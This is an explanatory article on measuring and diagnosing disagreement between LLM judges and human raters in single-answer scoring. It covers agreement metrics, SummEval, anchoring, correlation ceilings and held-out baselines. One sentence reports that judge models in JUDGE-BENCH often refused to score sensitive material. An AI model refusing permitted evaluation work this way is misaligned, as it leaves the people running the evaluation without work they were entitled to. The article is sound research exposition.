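# Why LLM judges and human raters disagree when scoring single answers, with and without examples in the prompt

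## How LLM judges score text and how their agreement with people is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a great deal of text that can follow written instructions and answer in words. An LLM judge is an LLM instructed to score or grade a text, such as a summary, a chatbot's reply, a student's essay, or a note explaining a code change. People used to do almost all of this work, but many researchers and companies now give it to LLMs because human rating is slow and expensive. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists as another advantage that a model can explain its score in writing.

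LLM judges often score text differently from people, and the right fix depends on the cause. The judge may be too generous, use the wrong criteria, or apply the right criteria badly. The human raters may also disagree among themselves, in which case no judge could match them all.

### Direct assessment and in-context learning

In direct assessment the judge sees one text by itself and gives it a score on a scale, or a label. Researchers also call this pointwise evaluation or single-answer grading. A prompt for it might read:

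> Below are a news article and a summary of it. Score the summary for coherence, meaning how well its sentences fit together into one organised account. Use a whole number from 1 (disconnected sentences) to 5 (well organised throughout). Reply with the number only.
>
> Article: [text of the article]
>
> Summary: [text of the summary]

The criteria and the scale together make up the rubric, and some rubrics are more specific than others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a single score from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh depth against accuracy, or what separates a 6 from a 7.

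A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its score is usually the digit it writes. The model also assigns a probability to every digit it could have written, and some researchers average the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. If a judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, its score becomes 4.4. Narayanan (2026) scored summaries this way in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. Fractional scores work well for correlations, but researchers have to round them before counting exact matches.

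The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two texts and says which is better. This needs no scale, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. The two methods can also conflict, as Li and colleagues point out, because a text scored 5 does not always beat a text scored 4 when the same judge sees them side by side.

The sample prompt is zero-shot because it contains instructions but no examples. If it also included other articles and summaries with the scores people gave them, the model would adapt its behaviour to those examples without any change to its weights, the internal numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning, and each scored example is a demonstration. A prompt with a handful of demonstrations is few-shot, and one with dozens to hundreds is many-shot. Li and colleagues expect well-chosen examples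 to bring a judge closer to what its user wants, especially on complex or ambiguous tasks, but in practice examples often fail to help.

### SummEval

A good deal of the evidence about LLM judges comes from a dataset older than the practice itself. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected the summaries that 16 automatic systems had written of each, 1,600 summaries in all. Human raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

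- coherence, or how well the sentences build into an organised whole;
- consistency, meaning that the summary states only what the article supports;
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences, including grammar and formatting;
- relevance, the selection of important content without repetition or padding.

Five crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts who had written papers or a thesis on summarization scored each summary. Both groups had the same instructions. In a second round, the experts reviewed any scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and they could see the other experts' scores as they did so. The released data list the two groups' scores separately, so anyone can compare an LLM judge with either group.

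SummEval covers only systems from 2017 to 2019. The experts gave most of them an average consistency score above 4.8 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell a good summary from a better one.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose people and a judge score the same eight texts from 1 to 5:

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
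| Judge | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Exact agreement is the share of texts with identical scores. Only G and H match, so it is 25%. The measure counts a small difference the same as a large one, and it doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each gave a 5 to nine texts in ten, without reading any of them, would match on at least 81% of the texts on average.

Cohen's kappa does allow for luck. Its formula is

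$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the exact agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both raters kept their own mix of scores but handed them out at random. To find $p_e$, multiply the two raters' shares of each score and add up the products. People gave a 3 to two texts of the eight and so did the judge, which contributes 2/8 × 2/8. The 4s contribute 2/8 × 4/8 and the 5s contribute 1/8 × 2/8. The judge never used 1 or 2, so those add nothing. The total is 14/64, about 0.22, and kappa comes to 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In this plain form kappa still ignores distance: a gap of one point costs as much as a gap of four, although weighted versions repair that. It is also sensitive to the mix of scores. When nearly everything gets a 5, $p_e$ is so high that a few mismatches can bring kappa close to zero.

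Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with $D_o$ the average disagreement between scores of the same text and $D_e$ the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works for any number of raters and can give large gaps more weight than small ones. With the square of the gap as the measure of disagreement, $D_o$ in the example is 1.5, $D_e$ is 2.67 and alpha is 0.44. The ordinal version, which uses only the order of the scale points and how often raters chose each, gives 0.51. What alpha leaves out is the kind of disagreement, since steady generosity and random scatter can produce the same value.

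Correlation measures how consistently the judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores, even if the scores themselves differ. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the points on a plot of judge scores against human scores lie close to a rising straight line. Here it is 0.87. Adding a point to every judge score, or compressing the scores evenly into half the range, would not change it. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to the texts' ranks (0.86 here), while Kendall's compares the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order with the number they put in opposite order.

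"The judge disagrees with people" can therefore mean different things. This judge's agreement with people is barely better than chance when measured by kappa, but its scores correlate closely with theirs. Its average is 4 where theirs is 3, and it never goes below 3, yet it never scores a text below one that people scored lower. It would be serviceable for picking out the better summaries, apart from some ties, but useless for failing texts that deserve less than a 3, because all eight would pass.

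Real judges behave like this too. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two of the authors and three models scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same score as the first annotator only 19% of the time, with an alpha of 0.11, but its rank correlation was 0.51. Its scores were well above the annotator's on average. GPT-5 gave the same score 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.68 and a rank correlation of 0.69, almost the same as the second human's results. The claims came from three research systems, and every judge ranked the systems in the same order as the annotator did, so checking only that order would not have revealed the problem with Sonnet's scores.

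The choice of measure can change whether a judge appears to match human raters. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the average of three human experts, but only 27 of those also had a kappa with individual experts about as high as the experts had with each other.

### How closely judges and people agree

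In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that six chatbots had answered. They reported the best-known figure in the field, agreement of over 80%, which is about the same as between two people. On the first part of the questions, agreement was 85%, against 81% between two people. These figures leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of pairs when it compared answers directly and on 60% when it scored them singly, while people agreed with each other on 63%. Zheng and colleagues turned the single-answer scores into comparisons before matching them with human votes, so all of these figures measure agreement on which of two answers is better, not whether a judge and a person would give an answer the same score.

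That figure has hardly changed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and found exact agreement of 79 to 85%, again without ties, but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would still give a kappa above 0.75. Ties, which the percentage leaves out, presumably account for much of the rest. On another benchmark, whose labels record whether an answer is correct rather than whether someone preferred it, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

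JUDGE-BENCH is the broadest survey of how agreement varies, with 20 datasets and over 70,000 human-rated items. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave these items to 11 models, mostly with the same instructions given to the human raters. GPT-4o had the highest or joint-highest average agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.50 on graded scores and a kappa of 0.28 on labels. Its agreement varied widely between datasets. Its kappa was 0.84 on one instruction-following dataset and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations. Its rank correlation was 0.78 for recipes and 0.22 for one set of English–German translations. On SummEval it was 0.35, compared with 0.54 for the open model Mixtral-8x22B.

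Agreement also depended on the quality being judged. Every model did poorly on how engaging a text was, while GPT-4o did best on acceptability and verbosity. All the models agreed more closely with non-expert raters than with experts, and more closely on human writing than on machine output. Some of the worst results arose because models often refused to judge sensitive material, or explained themselves instead of answering, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random one. Still, the level of agreement among the human raters did not explain the variation in results. Better prompting was not a general solution either. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before answering, did not reliably raise agreement.

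Those models are now two years old. For direct assessment by newer ones, the most useful evidence is from He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, who tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three software-engineering tasks with scales of 1 to 5 or 0 to 4. They measured each judge's ordinal alpha with the pooled label, here the median of the human scores. For comparison they calculated a held-out-human baseline, the agreement of one rater with the median of the others. Four of their nine comparisons give the flavour:

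| What the judge scored | Held-out human | Best judge in the original study | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java code summaries: adequacy of content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

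All three fall short of a single human rater in every row, and they show no consistent gain over judges as old as GPT-4. The comparison was a little unfair to the newer models, because He and colleagues reused the original prompts word for word, and the original researchers had picked the judge and prompt that did best on their own data. A better prompt might well bring the newer models closer to people.

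Agreement is much higher on narrower questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which breaks the grading of software specifications into yes-or-no criteria, a single LLM verdict matched a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, and two human reviewers matched each other 89.6% of the time. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted factual answers into three classes and agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93% of them, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. Agreement can still vary widely between criteria within one task. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three models had a kappa with the human consensus of 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 on "Embellishes".

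### What counts as a root cause

The studies behind these figures differ in several respects at once, so the figures alone don't show whether, for example, graded scales or expert raters cause disagreement. From here on, "root cause" means a factor that changes the disagreement when it alone is changed.

Take length. If a judge gives long answers higher scores than people do, length may be responsible, or long answers may tend to have some other property that the judge overrates. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by changing length and adding no information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%. For the first two judges, then, padding by itself moved the verdict. (The weakness may have faded since: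 Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.)

Rater expertise may accompany disagreement without causing it. In JUDGE-BENCH, models agree more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But their expert and non-expert ratings come largely from different datasets, so the texts and tasks differ as well as the raters. In SummEval, both panels scored the same summaries, so Narayanan could change the panel while keeping the judge and summaries fixed. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern, with an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. By the definition above, the choice of panel is a root cause of disagreement on SummEval. Expertise itself may not be, because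 the experts also had a second round of rating, and Narayanan's comparison cannot separate its effect from that of expertise.

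## Checking what the human ratings can support

Someone who had only SummEval's crowdworker ratings would have decided that Narayanan's judge was useless and started rewriting its prompt.

An evaluator should check the human ratings first, because every later step of a diagnosis uses them as the reference, and a fault in the ratings will look like a fault in the judge. The ratings may be too noisy for any judge to match, they may have been influenced by the judge's scores, or they may consistently measure something other than what the rubric describes. To detect these problems, the evaluator should collect ratings from people who have not seen the judge's score, keep each rater's scores separate, and measure how well the raters agree. Finally, the evaluator should score a held-out rater and the judge against comparable targets.

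### Blind and separate ratings

Showing raters the judge's score and asking them to correct it can save time, but it risks anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 with any of 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw the themes GPT-4 had suggested.

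Without suggestions, the crowd's majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them, but the work took no less time. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and superfluous labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels were the same. The substance of the data also changed, with the theme "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts in the unaided labels and 19 in the assisted ones.

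Anchoring also makes raters look more reliable than they are, because they all lean towards the same suggestion. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's themes in advance, full agreement among the five raters rose from 8% to 38%. Their task was ambiguous and their raters were crowdworkers, so experts scoring something more clear-cut may be harder to sway. Still, the effect is so large that ratings made with the judge's score in view can't be used to validate the judge. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* adds that many teams put corrections made this way back into the judge's prompt as examples, which passes the bias on to the judge.

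The judge's prompt should also leave out any score that the text has already received. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares judges' scores with and without details of an earlier attempt in the prompt, including its score, and warns that prior scores compromise a judge's independence.

Even in blind rating, people refine their criteria as they go, so they may judge the fortieth text by a different standard from the first. Raters can also anchor on one another. In SummEval's second round, the experts could see their colleagues' scores, and their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise must come from corrected mistakes and some from deference, but we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

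Many datasets release only an average or a majority vote, not each rater's separate scores. Narayanan checked 13 resources for a second dataset in which to compare two panels of raters, and only SummEval allowed the comparison text by text. Two of the others, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, release only the three most similar ratings out of as many as five, which makes their raters look more consistent than they were.

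### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

If many experts of the same kind scored a summary, their average score would settle at some value, which can be called the panel's consensus. One expert's score is that consensus plus an error, caused by anything from personal taste to a lapse of attention. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in consensus between texts rather than from error. The correlation between two raters' scores estimates the reliability of a single rating.

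Averaging several raters cancels some of the error. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

Even a judge that knew the consensus for every text would not correlate perfectly with the panel's mean, because some error remains in the mean. The highest correlation it could expect is $\sqrt{R_k}$, the correlation ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling for datasets in which some texts have more ratings, or noisier ones, than others. The perfect predictor's correlation with the mean rating is the square root of one variance divided by another:

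$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the consensus}}{\text{variance of the mean ratings}}}$$

The denominator is larger because it also includes rating error. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) separately derives the same bound, with an error term inversely proportional to the number of raters.

For coherence in SummEval, Narayanan estimated the reliability of a single expert at 0.559. For three experts, the formula gives

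$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.559}{1 + 2 \times 0.559} = 0.792$$

and the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.792} = 0.890$. Narayanan's judge reached 0.568. Noise in the ratings explains why no judge could expect to get above 0.89, but the remaining 0.32 needs another explanation. Hiring more experts wouldn't change this much, since five would raise the ceiling only to about 0.93.

The reliability of the mean also predicts how well the panel's averages would correlate with those of another, similar panel. Cumlin tested this prediction by splitting the raters of four datasets on speech, films and music into halves. On three of the datasets, the prediction was within 0.01 of the actual correlation. On the fourth, it was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30. By the same logic, the averages of a new panel of three SummEval experts should correlate at about 0.79 with those of the old one.

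A ceiling for the whole dataset can be misleading for part of it. Cumlin describes a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.873 overall but only 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling also fell, from 0.954 to 0.701, so the listeners' inconsistency explains only part of the drop, and the rest comes from the program.

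Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. The calculation also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If they influence one another, they share some errors, which the formula counts as consensus, so the ceiling comes out too high. This probably applies to SummEval's experts because of their second round of rating, so the true ceiling for coherence may be somewhat below 0.89. This ceiling holds only for Pearson correlation, not for kappa or alpha.

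### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

A more intuitive check is to ask how well a person would do in the judge's place. Researchers often wrongly answer this by comparing the judge's agreement with the pooled label to the raters' agreement with one another, then concluding that the judge is as good as a person if the two figures are similar.

This favours the judge, because a pooled label contains less error than an individual rating. In SummEval, two experts' coherence scores correlate at 0.559. If a fourth expert, exactly as reliable as the other three, were compared with the mean of their scores, the expected correlation would be $0.559/\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.559)/3}$, or about 0.67. That expert would seem much better than the others. The judge's 0.568 looks like human-level performance next to 0.559, but it is well below the 0.67 expected of a human expert in the same comparison.

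This mistake is easy to find in current work, including *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). In that study, three people scored a sample of texts without seeing the judge's scores, as they should. The paper says the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But it compares the judge's correlation with the consensus of all three raters to the average correlation between two raters.

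The held-out-human baseline removes most of this advantage, because the person faces a pooled label too. He and colleagues hold out every rater in turn and put all the resulting pairs of scores into a single ordinal alpha:

$$\alpha_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\left(\{(\tilde{h}_{i,-j},\, h_{ij})\}\right)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s score for text $i$, and $\tilde{h}_{i,-j}$ is the median of the other raters' scores for that text. The judge still has a small advantage because its target includes one more rater. An evaluator can remove this advantage by scoring the judge against the same reduced panels. The other fair option is to compare the judge's average agreement with individual raters to the raters' average agreement with one another, without pooling the ratings.

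For SummEval coherence, a held-out expert's scores correlate at 0.722 with the mean of the other two experts' scores. A single-rater reliability of 0.559 would imply a correlation of only 0.63. The gap may arise because the reliability estimate counts consistent differences in how generously experts score as noise, while these differences do not affect the held-out correlation. The judge's correlation is below both 0.722 and 0.63.

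Some published impressions reverse when models are compared with a held-out rater, the matched baseline. On code readability, Mistral Large's alpha of 0.28 is higher than the 0.23 among the nine student raters, but lower than a held-out student's 0.40. On how well commit messages (the notes that explain a code change) give the reason for the change, GPT-4's 0.75 is higher than the 0.69 among the six raters, but lower than a held-out rater's 0.78.

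### A reliable panel can measure the wrong thing

High reliability shows that raters are consistent, but not that they are judging what the rubric asks about, which is a question of validity. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable in this sense, and so is an instrument that consistently measures height when you need weight.

Narayanan's study is the clearest demonstration for LLM judges. It covers six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compares each with both SummEval panels. These are the correlations for the largest model, together with two comparisons between people:

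| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A weak judge can't explain the low correlations with crowdworkers in the second column, because the experts predict the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge does. Between the smallest judge model and the largest, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

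Random clicking can't be the reason either, because the crowdworkers agree with one another. The reliability of their mean score is 0.82 or 0.83 on every quality, while the experts' ranges from 0.71 to 0.96. An evaluator who checked only reliability would approve both panels. Correcting for noise wouldn't reveal the problem, because dividing the judge's coherence correlation with the crowdworkers by the ceiling of 0.91 set by their reliability still gives 0.03.

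Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores is explained by the system that wrote each summary and how much by the news article. The system accounts for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is no more than chance would produce. The article accounts for 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, where chance would produce about 6%. The crowdworkers' scores therefore depended partly on the article and hardly at all on the system, so they are no use for comparing summarization systems, which is the dataset's purpose.

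This check takes little effort and is worth repeating wherever several systems have written texts from the same sources. If systems that plainly differ get similar human scores, the evaluator should find out why before adjusting the judge.

The cause of the split remains unknown. Narayanan ruled out summary length. Narayanan also ruled out that crowdworkers gave an overall impression instead of scoring each quality, since their overall scores barely correlate with the experts' overall scores (0.07). The study covers one dataset, one model family and one prompt, and its criteria were not the exact instructions the raters received. It also doesn't prove that the experts were right, but Narayanan cites a precedent. In a 2021 machine translation study by Freitag and colleagues, professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently, and some automatic metrics matched the professionals'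 rankings more closely.

### Disputed texts

Even within one panel, an overall figure mixes texts that all the raters scored alike with texts that divided them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Beyond correlation*. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Across all items, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, slightly above the raters' 0.70 with one another. On the 58% of items where all five raters agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83, compared with a perfect 1.00 for the raters. On the most disputed 16%, the model's alpha was 0.37 and the raters' was 0.04.

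SummEval, which uses a five-point scale, showed the same pattern. Mistral Large's alpha for coherence was 0.35 on the summaries that all three experts scored alike and 0.55 on the summaries they disagreed about most. The experts' alpha with one another on those disputed summaries was 0.19. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that a judge's apparent similarity to people is largely an illusion created by the disputed items. Their simulation showed that even a program that assigns labels at random can appear to do better than people if enough of the human labels conflict.

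For example, suppose three people score a text 2, 3 and 5, so the median is 3. If we hold out each person in turn, their scores are 2, 0.5 and 2.5 points from the median of the other two, an average of 1.67. Scores from rolling a five-sided die would be 1.2 points from the panel's median on average. The text was classed as disputed only because these people's scores were far apart, and that selection makes them look worse than the die, which had no part in it.

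He and colleagues set out to measure how much of a judge's lead comes from this selection effect. They took three software-engineering benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of code, each with three ratings;
- 400 commit messages, each with six ratings;
- 124 code snippets, each with nine ratings for readability.

They sorted the texts by how closely the raters agreed and compared the judge with people within each group. Disagreement was common. All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of commit messages on how well they describe what changed, and to 21% on how well they explain why. GPT-4's alphas for the "why" question were as follows:

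| Spread of the six human scores | Share of messages | GPT-4 and pooled label | People with one another | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In the bottom row, the held-out baseline reduces GPT-4's large apparent lead over people from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. He and colleagues then split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group to pick out the disputed messages and the other to score GPT-4 and the held-out people. The lead shrank to 0.03. But GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 in its agreement with individual raters.

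On code summaries, GPT-4-turbo kept its lead against the matched baseline. For the disputed summaries, its alpha on adequacy of content was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while held-out people were close to zero. He and colleagues could not split a panel of only three raters, so they treated one rater as the judge and counted a summary as disputed when the other two disagreed. This human "judge" beat the people by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with GPT-4-turbo's smaller leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Since an ordinary rater also gets a lead on disputed texts, GPT-4-turbo's lead there is not evidence of better judgment.

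The selection effect also works in reverse, which weakens the other half of Elangovan and colleagues' argument. Where all the raters agree, their alpha is 1.00 by construction, and a new person would probably not match them perfectly either. To check this, He and colleagues held out one rater, selected the commit messages on which the others were unanimous, and then scored the held-out rater on those messages. That person's alpha was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly below both, so its shortfall on these messages is real. On code readability, the same check cut Mistral Large's shortfall from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

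Newer models showed the same pattern. On the messages with the most disputed "why" scores, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.50 to 0.56, higher than the people's alpha with one another (0.40) but lower than the held-out person's (0.57).

For evaluators who need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It measures how much closer the judge's scores are to individual human scores than random scores would be, then divides this by the same improvement for a person. A value of 0 means the judge does no better than random, and 1 means its scores are as close to people's as people's are to each other. Texts get more weight when people agree on them, and none when people agree no better than chance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.59 on the adequacy of Java summaries but −0.32 on their conciseness, so its conciseness scores were further from people's than random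 scores would be. The conciseness result is a much better place to start a diagnosis than any of the disputed texts.

All of this evidence comes from three benchmarks in one field, and some of the disputed groups are very small (nine snippets for readability). But the selection effect follows from arithmetic, so it should appear wherever someone uses the same ratings both to choose the disputed texts and to measure human performance on them.

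### Texts with several defensible scores

A single rater may think two scores are equally reasonable because the rubric is vague or the text lacks context. This can cause disagreement even when no one has made an error or holds a different opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that most rating tasks make people pick one score anyway, which loses information.

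Suppose ten people must say whether a comment is toxic, and five say yes. Perhaps five are sure it is toxic and five are sure it isn't. Or perhaps all ten think it depends on how one reads the instructions, and each picked an answer more or less arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced answers can't distinguish these cases, even with more raters, unless the task tells raters what to do when more than one answer fits.

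The missing information matters because judges and people may choose differently when they are unsure. A judge that always picks "no" when in doubt will disagree with a person who always picks "yes", even if both consider the same answers reasonable. On 11 tasks, Guerdan and colleagues asked eight commercial models for a single answer and for every answer they considered reasonable. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubt. On SummEval fluency, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

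This can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced answers, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. Measured against the full sets of reasonable answers, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions on which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The human ratings behind this result are partly hypothetical, because the datasets contained only forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and they tried a range of values. The experiment shows how badly the usual method can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

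Guerdan and colleagues first suggest adding an instruction for cases where more than one answer is reasonable. A yes-or-no task can include a "maybe" option for these cases. On a five-point scale, the instruction could be to give the lower score when two seem to fit. If adding an instruction isn't possible, raters can mark every score they would accept. For existing ratings, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both a single score and all acceptable scores on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

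### Whether a more consistent judge is a better rater

If an LLM judge applies the same standard every time, its disagreements with human raters could be the raters' mistakes, since people get tired and change their minds. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites earlier work in which automated judges sometimes produced a more stable consensus than individual human raters, though it still calls for validation against physicians. In Han and colleagues' comparison of 54 judges, four agreed with the experts very slightly more than the experts agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 against 0.801. Han and colleagues call these four judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable or merely oversimplify.

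Evidence on whether LLM judges score consistently is mixed. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges often contradict their own earlier scores when run again. The judges tested by Elangovan and colleagues were more consistent than that finding might suggest. Across 20 runs on SummEval coherence, with settings chosen to maximise variation, each judge's agreement with itself had an alpha of 0.74 to 0.83, compared with 0.55 between experts.

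But consistency only removes random error. A judge that gives every long summary an extra point will do so on every run, so averaging a hundred runs won't remove it. Human errors are more likely to differ between raters and cancel out when their ratings are averaged. A consistent judge is therefore more accurate than one person only if its systematic errors are smaller than that person's systematic and random errors combined.

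On SummEval coherence, the judge was a worse guide to the expert consensus than a single expert. One expert's expected correlation with the consensus is about 0.75, the square root of the single-expert reliability of 0.559. The judge's estimated correlation is 0.64, its observed 0.568 divided by the ceiling of 0.890. The judge did worse even though its scores had almost no inconsistency to remove, since Narayanan read them directly from its probabilities, with no random sampling.

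The case for LLM judges is stronger on code readability, where individual ratings are very noisy. CodeVisionary, a system in which several LLM agents score a text and then negotiate, had an alpha of 0.52 with the students' median, compared with 0.40 for a held-out student. When He and colleagues scored both against the same eight students, the system's lead was statistically significant. Replacing one student with CodeVisionary might well bring the scores closer to the whole panel's.

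Even if an LLM judge agrees with the panel more closely than one of the panel's members does, agreement figures can't show that the judge is better than the panel, because they treat the panel as correct. Showing that it is better requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as texts in which the evaluator has planted known errors.

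## Separating differences in scale use from differences in ranking

Once the human ratings have passed these checks, the next step is to find out how much of the gap comes from how the judge uses the scale. Two judges' scores can be equally far from human scores on average, even if one judge scores every summary a point too high and the other scores good summaries no higher than bad ones. Subtracting a point from every score corrects only the first problem.

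### Leniency, compression and ranking error

Let $J$ be the judge's score for a text and $H$ the human score. The mean squared difference between them splits exactly into three parts:

$$\overline{(J-H)^2} = (\bar{J}-\bar{H})^2 + (s_J-s_H)^2 + 2\,s_J s_H(1-r)$$

Here $\bar{J}$ and $\bar{H}$ are the judge's and people's mean scores, $s_J$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations (how widely the scores spread around their means), and $r$ is the Pearson correlation. The difference in means measures leniency, or how much higher the judge's scores are than people's on average. When the judge's scores spread less than people's, the difference in standard deviations measures this score compression. The last term is ranking error, the disagreement over which texts are better.

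In the eight-text example, people's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The judge's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the correlation is 0.87. The formula gives

$$1.50 = 1.00 + 0.27 + 0.23$$

Leniency therefore accounts for two thirds of the gap. The judge never reversed the human order, but it made some ranking error by giving the same score, 4, to four texts that people scored 2, 3, 3 and 4.

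Leniency is the easiest part of the disagreement to correct. Subtracting one point from every judge score cuts the error from 1.50 to 0.50 without changing the prompt.

Compression is harder to undo than its share of the error suggests. Stretching the judge's scores until they spread as widely as people's reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.40, not to 0.23, because it enlarges the judge's mistakes along with its correct distinctions. A slightly gentler stretch leaves an error of 0.375, the lowest any rescaling can reach on these eight texts. It replaces the judge's 3, 4 and 5 with 1.5, 3 and 4.5, the average human scores of the texts that received each judge score.

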